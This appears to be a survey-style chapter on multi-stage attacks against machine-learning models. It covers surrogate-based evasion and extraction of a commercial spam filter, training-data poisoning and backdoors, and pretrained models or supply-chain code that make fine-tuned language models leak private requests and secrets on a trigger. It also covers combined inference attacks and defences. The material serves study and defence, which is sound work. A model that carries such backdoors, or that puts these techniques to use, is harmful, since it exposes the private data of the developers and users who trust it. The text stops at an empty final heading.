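
### When a close copy still fails

A surrogate can match the target's answers and still have different gradients. In pictures of digits, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so its weight has no effect, and two models could give a corner pixel very different weights and still agree on every ordinary digit. An attack that brightens the corner might then fool the surrogate but not the target.

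A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness to an attacker. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier of road signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%. In their tests on digits, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the surrogate's architecture. The largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image.

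SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), a security practitioner's account, describes an attack chain that failed at the last step. The targets were three models that detect obfuscated scripts, meaning scripts whose author has disguised what they do. The practitioner had each target label 3,000 scripts, trained several types of surrogate on the labels, and altered scripts until the most promising surrogate classified them as harmless. The targets still classified the altered scripts as obfuscated.

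The surrogates that best matched the targets' labels often did not produce the adversarial examples that transferred best. The comparison is rough, because the neural-network surrogates needed a different attack from the others. One likely reason for the failure is that the surrogates had learned from yes-or-no labels, which contain less information than a probability such as 0.73. The attack also altered numerical measurements of a script, which are hard to turn back into a script that still runs, a difficulty that does not arise when changing the pixels of an image.

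### Why the Proofpoint filter was easier to copy

The copied spam filter avoided both problems. According to AVID, Proofpoint's filter gave each word a numerical score and rejected an email if its overall score was too low. The researchers could therefore learn from graded scores and use the copy to choose better words for an email that a person would still understand.

*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) accompanied a talk at the DerbyCon security conference and included the scored emails the pair had collected, along with the code for the copy. Anyone who downloaded these could start at the second step of the chain, even if Proofpoint's customers had since removed the scores from their email headers.

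The case is evidence that the chain can work against a commercial product, but NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives neither the number of emails collected nor the share that got through, so there is no success rate to compare with the experiments. The flaw's low severity rating comes from version 3 of the standard scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in another public database, rates it medium under version 2.

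### Attacking the target without a copy

An attacker can also skip the surrogate and search for an adversarial example on the target itself, using each answer to choose the next query. Papernot and colleagues describe one such attack by Xu and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to disguise malware. The algorithm found 500 working variants in six days, but it relied on the classifier's probabilities and made so many queries that Xu and colleagues considered the attack unusable against a remote target.

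The better route depends on how many successful examples the attacker wants. Building a surrogate costs Q queries once. If a share *t* of its examples transfer, each success takes an average of 1/t further queries. A direct attack has no initial cost but takes *q* queries for each success. For *n* successes, the surrogate is cheaper when

Q + n/t < n × q, or n > Q / (q − 1/t)

Suppose a surrogate takes 800 queries to build and 80% of its examples transfer, while a direct attack takes 100 queries per success. The surrogate then uses fewer queries in total from the ninth success onward. With figures closer to the translation experiment (4.5 million queries and 20% transfer), and a direct attack that takes 1,000 queries per success, the attacker would need more than 4,500 successes before the surrogate saved queries. The query counts for direct attacks are invented, and real ones vary widely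 with the model and the information it returns.

A direct attack sends many variants of one input shortly before it succeeds, and a defender may notice them. An attacker with a surrogate can make the queries weeks earlier and then send a single altered input. An attacker can also combine the two methods by starting a direct search from an example made on a surrogate.

### Hiding or rounding the scores

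Returning only labels blocks the equation-solving attack, because the attacker no longer has a value for *p*. It also makes other kinds of copying slower. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy simple models with over 99% agreement from labels alone, but this took up to 100 times as many queries. Papernot and colleagues used only labels, discarding the probabilities that Amazon's service returned.

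Rounding the scores has less effect. For logistic regression models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it remained much better than copying from labels. Some decision trees were more sensitive, and rounding their scores to three or four places severely reduced the attack's success.

Hiding scores is still worthwhile when honest users don't need them, but it would not have stopped the attack on the translation systems. Wallace and colleagues used only the translations, which a translation service has to return.

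### Detecting and limiting queries

A defender can watch for unusual queries, such as images that differ from one another by the same small step. Oliynyk and colleagues class monitoring as a reactive defence, which tells the owner about a theft but can't protect the model by itself. They warn that attackers can fool many defences against model stealing and that others work only under specific conditions.

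Papernot and colleagues point out that several users can split the queries. If 20 accounts divide 800 queries, each sends only 40, which looks like light use. The attack on translation would also be difficult to detect, because its queries were ordinary sentences, unusual mainly in their number.

A query limit works only if it is lower than the number of queries an attacker needs and higher than the number honest customers need. Such a limit is unrealistic for a small classifier that an attacker can copy with 800 queries. It is more promising for complex models, since Papernot and colleagues found that larger inputs and more complex targets increased the number of queries needed to train a surrogate. Charging for queries did little to deter copying in these experiments, where the largest estimated bill was about $10.

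### Giving answers that mislead the copy

Wallace and colleagues tried to spoil the surrogate's training without making the translations much worse. Their defence generates 100 alternative translations of a sentence and discards those too different from the original translation. From the rest, it returns the one that would push a surrogate's training furthest in the wrong direction. The defender doesn't know the attacker's surrogate, so the defence estimates this direction using ten saved versions of a model of its own.

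In a laboratory test, 38% of the nonsense attacks transferred from the copy to an undefended translation model. The defence reduced this to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on how different the alternative translations could be. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data had a transfer rate of 11.5%, so no defence of this kind is likely to bring the rate to zero. The defence prevented roughly 20% to 40% of the additional errors that copying made possible above that baseline. It also made translations slightly worse for honest users and required computing 100 candidates per sentence.

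### Training the target to resist

If the attacker already has a copy, the defender can still make the target harder to fool. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on adversarial examples and attacked them in two ways. In the last two columns of the table, a lower success rate means a better defence.

| Pixel change in training | Pixel change in attack | Success of examples made on the target | Success of examples made on a surrogate |
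|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training on small changes, the target was easier to fool through a surrogate than directly. This was due to *gradient masking*, meaning the training had made the target's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. An attacker could still find that weakness using the surrogate's gradients. A second defence, defensive distillation, failed in the same way. It stopped attacks that used the target's own gradients but not attacks that used a surrogate's.

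White-box access is therefore not always the worst case in practice. The direct attack in this test was the single-step fast gradient sign method, and a stronger white-box attack would probably have found the same weakness. Someone who tests a defence with only a simple white-box attack may conclude that it works, even though an attack built on a surrogate would defeat it.

Training on larger changes gave much better protection, but about one in ten transferred examples still succeeded when the attacker made larger changes than those used in training. The training examples were made using the target itself. A defender could also make some using surrogates, which would be closer to what this attacker sends. Besides reducing evasion, adversarial training can affect how easily an attacker extracts the model.

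## How does tampering with training prepare a later attack?

An attacker who tampers with training changes the model, then exploits the change by querying the finished version. The attacker may want the model to give a wrong answer at a chosen moment, or to reveal data that other people supplied. Months can pass between the two stages, and the attacker needs no access to the system in the meantime.

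### Backdoors as two-stage attacks

A backdoor is the simplest example. If *r* is the trigger pattern and *t* is the class the attacker wants, the attacker tries to produce a model *f* for which

f(x) = the correct class, and f(x + r) = t

for nearly every picture *x*. The condition on unaltered pictures keeps the model's owner from noticing anything wrong, while the condition on pictures with the trigger is what the attacker exploits later.

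A backdoor attack needs both stages, because the trigger pattern has no special effect on an ordinary model, and a backdoored model behaves normally until the pattern appears in an input. A defender can therefore stop the attack by detecting either the backdoor or the pattern.

### Designing the model and the input together

Both checks become harder if the attacker designs the poisoned model and the altered input together. In TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger that activates neurons ordinary pictures rarely activate, then retrains the model to respond to it. Retraining can change which neurons respond, so the trigger may suit the finished model poorly. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) instead adjusts the input to suit the current model, retrains the model on the adjusted input, and repeats both steps, usually for fewer than 20 rounds.

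An attacker who alters both the input and the model can change each one less. Altering only the input takes a larger and more visible change, because the input has to cross the decision boundary. If the attacker alters only the model, the boundary has to stretch to the original input, and the model also misclassifies other inputs in the stretched region. Moving the input part of the way reduces how far the boundary has to stretch.

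Pang and colleagues model the stretched region as a cap sliced off a sphere. In three dimensions, halving the height of a shallow cap leaves about a quarter of its volume, and the reduction is greater in more dimensions. A small change to the input can therefore keep many other inputs from being affected. Real decision boundaries are not spheres, but the experiments showed the same pattern. On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the pixel change that an input-only attack needed cut the damage to the model's other answers by more than 48%. The absolute reduction was small, because poisoning the model without changing the input had lowered its accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points.

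The combination also made the model more confident in the wrong answer. On pictures of skin lesions, changing only the input, with a fifth of the attack's full pixel change, produced an average confidence of about 0.25 in the attacker's chosen class. Poisoning alone, with a fifth of its full damage to the model, produced about 0.4. The joint attack, which could make both of these changes, produced more than 0.8. This comparison overstates the benefit of designing the two attacks together, because the joint attack could change both the input and the model, while each single attack could change only one.

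The comparison with TrojanNN is fairer because both methods use a trigger and a poisoned model. With triggers of the same size and transparency, joint design raised the success rate by 39 percentage points in one traffic-sign test and 36 points in one CIFAR-10 test.

An attacker can also divide the change between the input and the model to influence which detectors catch the attack. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, shifting more of the change into the input raised one input detector's detection rate from 17% to 53% and lowered a model detector's rate from 63% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, a balance between the two kept three detectors' rates at 29%, 43% and 29%. These attacks assumed white-box access to image classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

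### Making a training record easier to detect

Tampering with training can also help an attacker learn whether someone's record was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, relies on a model responding differently to records it trained on; the next section covers it without tampering. To help, the tampering has to increase how much the original record's presence changes the model's response. Adding correct copies of the record doesn't do this, because the model then becomes confident about that record whether or not the original was present.

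For example, suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among the three training records nearest to an input. To find out whether a target record was in the training data, the attacker adds an exact copy with the correct label, an exact copy with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. The attacker then queries the classifier once with the target. If the target was already in the data, the three nearest records are the target and its two exact copies, so the correct label wins by two votes to one. If it was absent, the altered copy is the third nearest record, and the wrong label wins.

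In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) produced a similar effect in neural networks by adding several copies of a picture to the training data, all with the same wrong label. These copies lower the model's confidence in the correct label, so one correctly labelled original has a large influence. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was 99.99% to 100% with the original in the training data and 99.98% to 100% without it. With 16 mislabelled copies added, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% with the original and 0% to 2.4% without it. An attacker who saw a confidence above 2.4% could then infer that the original had been in the data.

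They tested this on 250 random CIFAR-10 pictures, using 128 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. They also used the approach to infer people's gender from partial records in a demographic dataset and to recover six-digit numbers hidden in the training text of small GPT-2 models.

| Goal | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning | Poison added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a training picture | Share of training pictures found, with 0.1% false alarms | 7% | 59% | 8 copies per picture |
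| Infer gender | Share of women identified, with 0.1% false alarms | 1% | 30% | 16 copies per record |
| Recover a six-digit number | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 | 64 sentences |

The last row assumes a powerful attacker who both adds the 64 sentences and chooses the text just before the secret. Adding the sentences alone gave an average gain equivalent to cutting the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

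Poisoning did the most harm to the records that had been safest. For the 5% of pictures hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. The rate for the easiest 5% changed little, because the ordinary attack already found 73% of them. A person whose record looks typical can't assume it is safe from a poisoning attacker.

Poisoning the training data also reduces the computation needed for the later attack. Strong membership inference normally requires *shadow models*, which the attacker trains with and without the target record for comparison. With 16 mislabelled copies, applying a single confidence threshold to all pictures identified 43% of training pictures at the same false-alarm rate, without any shadow models. The same method did no better than guessing on an unpoisoned model.

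### Learning about the whole dataset

Poisoning can also help with property inference. To estimate a group's share of the training data, the attacker adds records from that group, all with the same label, and checks whether the trained model's predictions for the group follow the added records or the genuine ones.

Suppose the attacker supplies 100 of 1,000 training records, all from the group and all labelled "yes", and 40% of the group's genuine records are also labelled "yes". If the group makes up 10% of the 900 genuine records, it has 90 of them, including 36 labelled "yes". With the attacker's records added, 136 of the group's 190 records (72%) are labelled "yes", so a simple model will predict "yes" for similar inputs. If the group makes up 60% of the genuine records, 316 of its 640 records (49%) are labelled "yes", and the model will predict "no".

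A proof in *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) uses this dependence for borderline inputs, assuming the learning algorithm's predictions are close to the best possible. *SNAP* (2022) extends the problem to estimating a group's exact share and detecting whether the data contains any of its members. Its attacker can see output probabilities and tries to add little enough poison that the model still performs its task.

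### Pretrained models that capture data

Developers often download a pretrained model and *fine-tune* it, meaning they train it further on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes an attacker who alters the model's weights before the developer downloads it, so that fine-tuning writes some of the developer's data into those weights.

The alteration sets up units that only a few inputs activate. If an input *x* activates such a unit, one training step changes the unit's weights *w* and its constant *b* by

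change in w = −η × g × x, and change in b = −η × g

where η is the size of the step and *g* measures how the unit's output affects the error. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*, the private input. Later training would normally overwrite this information, so Feng and Tramèr designed each unit to switch itself off after capturing an input. In their simplest design, this works with probability 1 − 1/C for a task with C classes, or 90% of the time with ten classes.

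They recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from an image model and near-perfect sentences from BERT, an older language model. The altered models were less accurate than the originals, and units that failed to switch off could ruin the fine-tuning. The reported results come from runs where this did not happen.

Recovering the data this way requires the fine-tuned weights. For a simple image classifier, the researchers also recovered a captured picture using fewer than 10,000 black-box queries. They used model extraction to find the weights of the altered units, then calculated the picture from them. This attack has three stages: tampering with the model, extracting the weights, and recovering the data.

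### Recovering fine-tuning data from language models

Later attacks on language models need only the models' text answers. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat user requests from their training data when given a secret instruction. After the models were fine-tuned on new data, the same instruction made them produce requests from that new data. The researchers tested four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 samples.

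The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the requests word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew all the words that requests began with. An attacker could have recovered some of the requests without tampering. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the secret instruction recovered 39.6% of the requests from the altered version and 9.1% from an ordinary one.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack depends on developers training the model to predict users' requests as well as the responses, which is the default in several open-source tools. Training only on the responses should therefore leave this attacker much less to recover, though the responses may be private too.

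A different approach targets short random strings, such as passwords for online services, which language models don't easily memorise. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the code supplied with a model rather than the model's weights. During fine-tuning, the code finds likely secrets and makes the model memorise them in a form the attacker can request later. It also adds a check value, which helps the attacker tell a real secret from an invented one.

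Tampering with code is closer to conventional hacking, but the attacker still retrieves secrets from the training text by querying the model. Across three tasks, the attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets, while an attack that altered only the weights recovered none. The model's performance on its main task fell by less than 3%. The researchers had to plant the secrets because such material has been removed from public datasets. Recovery from a 3-billion-parameter model fell to 67% when the share of secrets in the training text rose from 0.37% to 0.68%.

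### How much the attacker must control

The attacks differ in what the attacker has to supply and what access they need afterwards.

| Attack | Supplied before or during training | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Poisoned samples or a poisoned model | The ability to submit an input with the trigger |
| Detecting one picture | 8 mislabelled copies, in a training set of 25,000 | The picture, or a similar one, and the model's confidence scores |
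| Capturing data in weights | A pretrained model | The fine-tuned weights, or many queries to a simple model |
| Recovering user requests | A pretrained language model | Many text answers |
| Recovering secrets | The code that comes with a model | Text answers |

Larger training sets may not give much protection against backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. An attacker who can place that many documents online may therefore threaten a large model as easily as a small one.

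This finding may not extend to every kind of poisoning. The attacker's 100 records in the example about a group's share would have little effect among a million genuine ones. Tramèr and colleagues also studied an attacker who supplies half the training data and tries to expose everyone else's records. The detection rate rose only from 9% to 16%, again with 0.1% false alarms. Such an attacker is plausible when two hospitals pool records to train a model, but in few other settings.

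Supplying the model itself is fairly practical, because an attacker can publish one on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The site hosted nearly 500,000 models when Feng and Tramèr wrote their paper. The attacker then has to wait for somebody with valuable data to choose the model.

### Filtering and further training

Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide their poison. A filter for duplicate pictures would find eight copies of the same picture and leave at most one mislabelled copy. In their experiment, one copy raised the detection rate by a factor of 1.75, while eight copies raised it by a factor of about 8. The filter would have to ignore labels when comparing pictures, or it might keep both the original and the mislabelled copy.

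An attacker could respond by making each copy slightly different. In a test where the attacker had only a similar picture, the detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6, which suggests that exact copies aren't essential. A defender would then have to remove near-duplicates, which risks discarding genuine data. This filter also doesn't stop tampering before the developer downloads the model.

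Further training does not reliably remove the changes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for longer, their attack could recover more of the private requests because the model had learned them better. After Pang and colleagues retrained their poisoned models on adversarial examples, an ordinary adversarial attack succeeded less than 40% of the time on skin lesions. The jointly designed attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, with a maximum pixel change 30 times smaller.

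Limiting access to the finished model may work better. If a hospital fine-tunes a model and only its own staff can use it, an outsider who supplied the original model has no way to collect the data. For public services, a query limit could slow the attack. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers for each likely opening word, or up to 100,000 answers for the 50 most common words. But recovering a few valuable secrets would take far fewer queries.

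### Checking a model before using it

The easiest defence is to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. Wen and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained models to improve membership inference. They recommend that publishers release *checksums*, short codes calculated from a file that show whether it has changed. Comparing checksums can detect an altered copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker or if the publisher's training data was already poisoned.

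Developers can also check for tampering by testing a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked an altered model for its training data in different words from the secret instruction. It revealed 26.7% of the requests in that data, compared with 4.6% for an ordinary model, a difference that would have raised suspicion. When they used a string of nonsense as the secret instruction, the same test recovered only 6.2%, while the nonsense instruction itself still recovered 35.9%.

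Inspecting the code did not work either. Four code scanners raised no alerts about Li and colleagues' program, and none of 30 reviews by two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the theft. The researchers acknowledge that a person who carefully traced the data flow might find it. Refusing to run code supplied with a model would block this attack, but nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code.

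Pang and colleagues combined a check of the model with a check of each input to detect backdoors in image classifiers. The combination detected their jointly designed attack slightly better than the input check alone, by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Training with *differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the model, usually by capping each example's effect on a training step and adding random noise. Access to the model can then multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget, except for a small permitted chance of failure. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1, 55 for ε = 4, and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8.

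The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the training data is poisoned. Developers often accept a large ε to preserve accuracy, assuming that real attacks reveal much less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr showed that this assumption is unsafe when the pretrained model is untrusted. In tests on image classifiers with part of the network frozen, an attacker who could only query the finished model learned nearly as much as the theory allows.

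A smaller ε gives better protection but removes more of the benefit of fine-tuning. With ε = 4, the attack by Li and colleagues recovered no secrets, but the model lost more than half of its gain from fine-tuning. The attacker's code could also detect the protection and switch it off. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) warns that differential privacy may also fail to hide facts about a whole group, because it limits the effect of one record and a group's share of the data depends on many.

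Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler defence that caps the error each example can contribute to training. Under a moderate cap, poisoning with several copies weakened the attack, but membership inference without poisoning still worked well. Under a very strict cap, membership inference without poisoning was little better than guessing, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

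Removing secrets from the data before fine-tuning protects them no matter how the attacker has altered the model. The search rules used by Li and colleagues found about 99% of the sensitive strings in a collection of real emails, and 84% of the strings they flagged were actually sensitive. A defender could use similar rules to clean the data and would have the advantage of working on the original text. Removal suits passwords and account numbers, which a model rarely needs, but it can't protect medical histories if the model has to learn from them.

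## How can one inference about a model sharpen the next?

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's training can still attack the finished model twice, using what the first attack reveals to improve the second. Liu and colleagues tested four such pairs of attacks on image classifiers, measuring how much information from the first, *supporting* attack improved the second, *primary* attack.

The supporting attack can guide the choice of training data during preparation, add information about each record during execution, or help correct the primary attack's outputs during evaluation. The table gives the accuracy of each primary attack against a ResNet18 model trained on CIFAR-10.

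| Supporting attack | Primary attack | Point of contact | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | Preparation | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Execution | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | Execution | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Property inference | Membership inference | Evaluation | 63.1% | 66.9% |

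The two membership attacks have different starting accuracies because the attackers have different data. The attacker who uses adversarial examples has pictures similar to the training data and trains a shadow model on them. The other attacker has some of the real training pictures.

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with two other architectures, DenseNet121 and VGG19, and two other datasets, CelebA (photographs of faces) and Places (photographs of scenes). Their toolkit, CoAT, separates the attacks from the code that combines them, so other researchers can substitute newer attacks.

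### Why the distance to an adversarial example reveals membership

Training usually makes a model more confident about the records it learns from, which moves the decision boundary away from them. An attacker therefore has to alter a training record more than an unseen one to change the model's answer.

A linear model with two classes shows the connection. Let z = w·x + b be the model's score for a record *x*. Then

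confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and distance to the boundary = |z| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. If w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖ = 5. A record with a score of 2 gets 88% confidence and lies 0.4 from the boundary, while a record with a score of 10 gets 99.995% confidence and lies 2 from it.

Two papers used this idea to attack models that return only a label. The attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) starts from a random point that the model classifies differently from the record being tested. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the record and measures the shortest distance it finds. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the attack predicts that the record was in the training data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) also found that training records lie farther from the boundary than other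 records. Hiding a model's confidence scores therefore doesn't prevent membership inference.

Li and Zhang used the distance as their only evidence, while Liu and colleagues added it to the confidence scores and other information that a membership attack already uses. In the linear example, adding the distance would not help, because ‖w‖ is the same for every record and the distance therefore follows from the confidence. But the boundary of a neural network is curved, so two records with the same confidence can lie at different distances from it.

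The distance is only a rough measurement. Liu and colleagues stop searching as soon as the model's answer changes, so they measure the distance to the first adversarial example they find, which may not be the nearest. Even a search designed to find the nearest one often fails. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), the search used in earlier label-only attacks missed the best boundary point for more than half of the records tested.

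### How useful is the better membership attack?

Accuracy is a poor guide to how many people an attacker can identify with confidence. Although accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.1%, the share of members found rose only from 0.4% to 0.6% when Liu and colleagues allowed false alarms on just 0.1% of non-members. The distance therefore improved many uncertain guesses but produced very few reliable identifications.

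False alarms matter more when most candidates are not members. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, and the attack correctly classifies 85.1% of both members and non-members. It flags 85 members but also about 1,475 non-members, so only about 5% of the candidates it flags are members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) similarly criticizes most of the attacks it covers for high false-alarm rates or for poor precision when members are realistically rare.

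The white-box results are far stronger. On the same model, adding the distance raised the share of members found from 0.3% to 87.9%, again with 0.1% false alarms. This gain is hard to reconcile with the result for LiRA, a leading membership attack that compares many shadow models. Adding the distance to LiRA raised its share only from 12.0% to 14.4%. On Places, the six white-box results with the distance added all fell between 48.6% and 50.1%, surprisingly uniform for three different architectures. Someone should reproduce these figures independently before a defender relies on them.

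### Estimating the training data before inferring an attribute

The largest gain in the table comes from using property inference to prepare attribute inference. The attacker trains shadow models on datasets with different proportions of records that have the attribute, and learns to recognise each proportion from a model's outputs. After estimating the proportion in the target model's training data, the attacker selects a more balanced set of examples for the attribute attack. The attribute attack needs white-box access because it infers the attribute from values inside the target model.

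The attacker samples each group at a rate of c × (1 − p), where *p* is the group's estimated share of the training data and *c* is the attacker's confidence in that estimate. Suppose 80% of the training pictures show animals and *c* is 0.95. The attacker keeps 19% of animal pictures and 76% of the others. From 1,000 pictures with the same 80:20 mix, this leaves 152 of each.

However, an attacker might not need property inference to balance the two groups, since they could count the attribute labels already on their own examples. Liu and colleagues don't report testing this simpler approach, so their results don't show how much the information from the target helped.

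The starting accuracy of 50% also suggests a broken attack. A classifier that labels every picture in a balanced test set positive gets 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.667. (The F1 score combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found.) Liu and colleagues report exactly these figures for the attack on its own. They attribute this to severe bias in the proportions of the attribute, which ordinary balancing might also have fixed.

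When the original attack worked, the gain was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.9% with DenseNet121 and from 90.5% to 92.1% with VGG19. Three of the nine combinations of model and dataset started at 50% and gained 39 to 42 percentage points, while the other six gained between 1.6 and 8.3 points. The baseline seems unstable, because a later table in the same paper gives 50.0% for the VGG19 attack that had scored 90.5%.

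In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker infers whether a picture shows an animal. The model's ordinary answer, such as "dog" or "truck", already reveals this, so the test provides little evidence about private information. The same is true of Places, where the attacker infers whether a scene is indoors. CelebA provides a better test, because the models classify cheekbones and neckties while the attacker infers whether a person has arched eyebrows. The gains on CelebA were 3.6 to 8.3 points.

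An attacker may guess correctly without learning anything from the target model. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, compares attribute inference with a baseline that fills in the missing attribute using separate data from the same population. A similar baseline for images would be a classifier the attacker trains without access to the target.

### Using distances to estimate a group's share

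Adversarial distances can also help with property inference. A model trained on few pictures of a group may place its boundary differently around that group, so the distances for a fixed set of pictures may reveal the group's share of the training data. Liu and colleagues give the property classifier these distances along with the model's ordinary outputs.

This improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 2 to 13 points. The rise from 89% to 96% in the table used 100 shadow models, and Liu and colleagues estimate that it avoided the need to train at least 300 more. They measured accuracy on 100 target models, so the rise is seven more correct answers. Chance could explain a good part of one such difference, but is unlikely to explain an improvement in all nine combinations.

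The extra information can also make the attack less accurate. With differential privacy at ε = 10, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% without the distances to 61% with them. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy outputs. The protected models classified fewer than a third of the test images correctly, so their distances probably contained little useful information.

### Correcting membership guesses with a group's share

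The remaining pair uses the group's share of the training data to adjust membership guesses. Suppose half of the candidate pictures come from the training set, and 80% of those show animals, compared with 50% of the rest. Before examining individual pictures, the attacker should give each animal picture a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62% chance of being a member, and every other picture a 29% chance.

This information is the same for all animal pictures, so it can't help the attacker tell one from another. That probably explains why the gain was only 3.8 points, from 63.1% to 66.9%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the corrected attack still found at most 0.2% of the members when the attacker could only query this model.

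It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the group's share. Liu and colleagues multiply the correction by the share minus one half, so it disappears when the two groups are equal in size. They say they used balanced models for attacks other than property inference. If that includes this test, the correction would have been zero. They also train another network to set the size of the correction, and that network might improve the guesses by itself.

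### Adding a third attack

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve property inference with adversarial distances, then used the result to prepare attribute inference. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, the three attacks together reached 90.1%, compared with 89.4% for property and attribute inference alone. The property attack used 1,000 shadow models and its confidence was already above 95%, so the distances could add little. A similar chain ending in membership inference raised accuracy on one Places model from 64.7% to 65.2%.

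A longer chain therefore isn't necessarily much stronger. Improving an early attack helps only if its errors were holding back a later one.

### Using known members to find others

*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that one inference can improve another. The attacker uses what they learn about some records to judge whether the rest were in the training data. For example, a model may be confident about a photograph because it was trained on that photograph or on a very similar one. If the attacker already knows that the similar one was in the training data, the model's confidence is weaker evidence that the first photograph was there too.

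The attack repeats three steps, up to ten times.

1. It trains shadow models and uses them to score every candidate record.
2. It selects the records it is most certain about, both members and non-members.
3. It trains new shadow models that always include the likely members and always exclude the likely non-members.

The attack uses the same method in every round, so it is closer to an iterative attack than to a chain of different attacks. With LiRA as the underlying attack and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raised the share of members found from 8.5% to 9.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.6% to 45.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

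Du and colleagues also tested whether the links between records caused the gain, a kind of control that the attribute inference experiment lacks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they divided 60,000 candidates into smaller and smaller groups, so that the attack could use fewer results when judging each record. At a false alarm rate of 0.001%, the share of members found fell steadily from 0.77% for one large group to 0.12% when the attack judged each record alone.

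The attack assumes that the attacker has a dataset containing all the target's training records and has to work out which half of the dataset the target was trained on. It is also slow, taking 35 hours on CIFAR-10 with eight high-end graphics processors, compared with about 6 hours for LiRA alone.

Capping each example's effect on training, without adding noise, reduced the cascading attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 9.7% to 2.8%. LiRA's success fell further, from 8.5% to 1.4%, so a defender who tested only LiRA would underestimate the remaining risk. The cap also lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 82%.

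### Later tests of other pairs

In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who share or sell their results. Someone searching for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and discard most of the answers, which another attacker could use to copy the model. *SoK* cites the attack pairs that Liu and colleagues studied and tests five new ones.

In one test, the attacker had to decide whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the training data. With independently trained shadow models, the attacker was right 70% of the time on CelebA and 55% on UTKFace, another collection of faces. Extracting the shadow models from the target raised these figures to 98% and 91.5%, even though their architecture differed from the target's. The CelebA baseline varied widely over five runs, but the gain was larger than that variation.

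In three other attack pairs, reconstructed training pictures improved membership, attribute and property inference, but using more of them did not always help. On one dataset, the share of members found at a low false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when reconstructions replaced half the attacker's data, then fell to 2.1% when they replaced three quarters. Duddu and colleagues suggest that errors in the reconstructions accumulate.

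In the remaining test, a backdoor made a model harder to copy. With the most queries on CIFAR-10 and the lowest level of poisoning, agreement between copy and target fell from 89.6% to 84.4%. But poisoning also lowered the target's accuracy from 87.4% to 78.2%, so the result doesn't show that a well-hidden backdoor would have the same effect.

Duddu and colleagues also point out that a supporting attack is useful only if it supplies something the attacker lacks. An attacker with white-box access gains nothing from extracting the model, and one who already has the training data doesn't need to estimate its composition.

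### What defenders can limit

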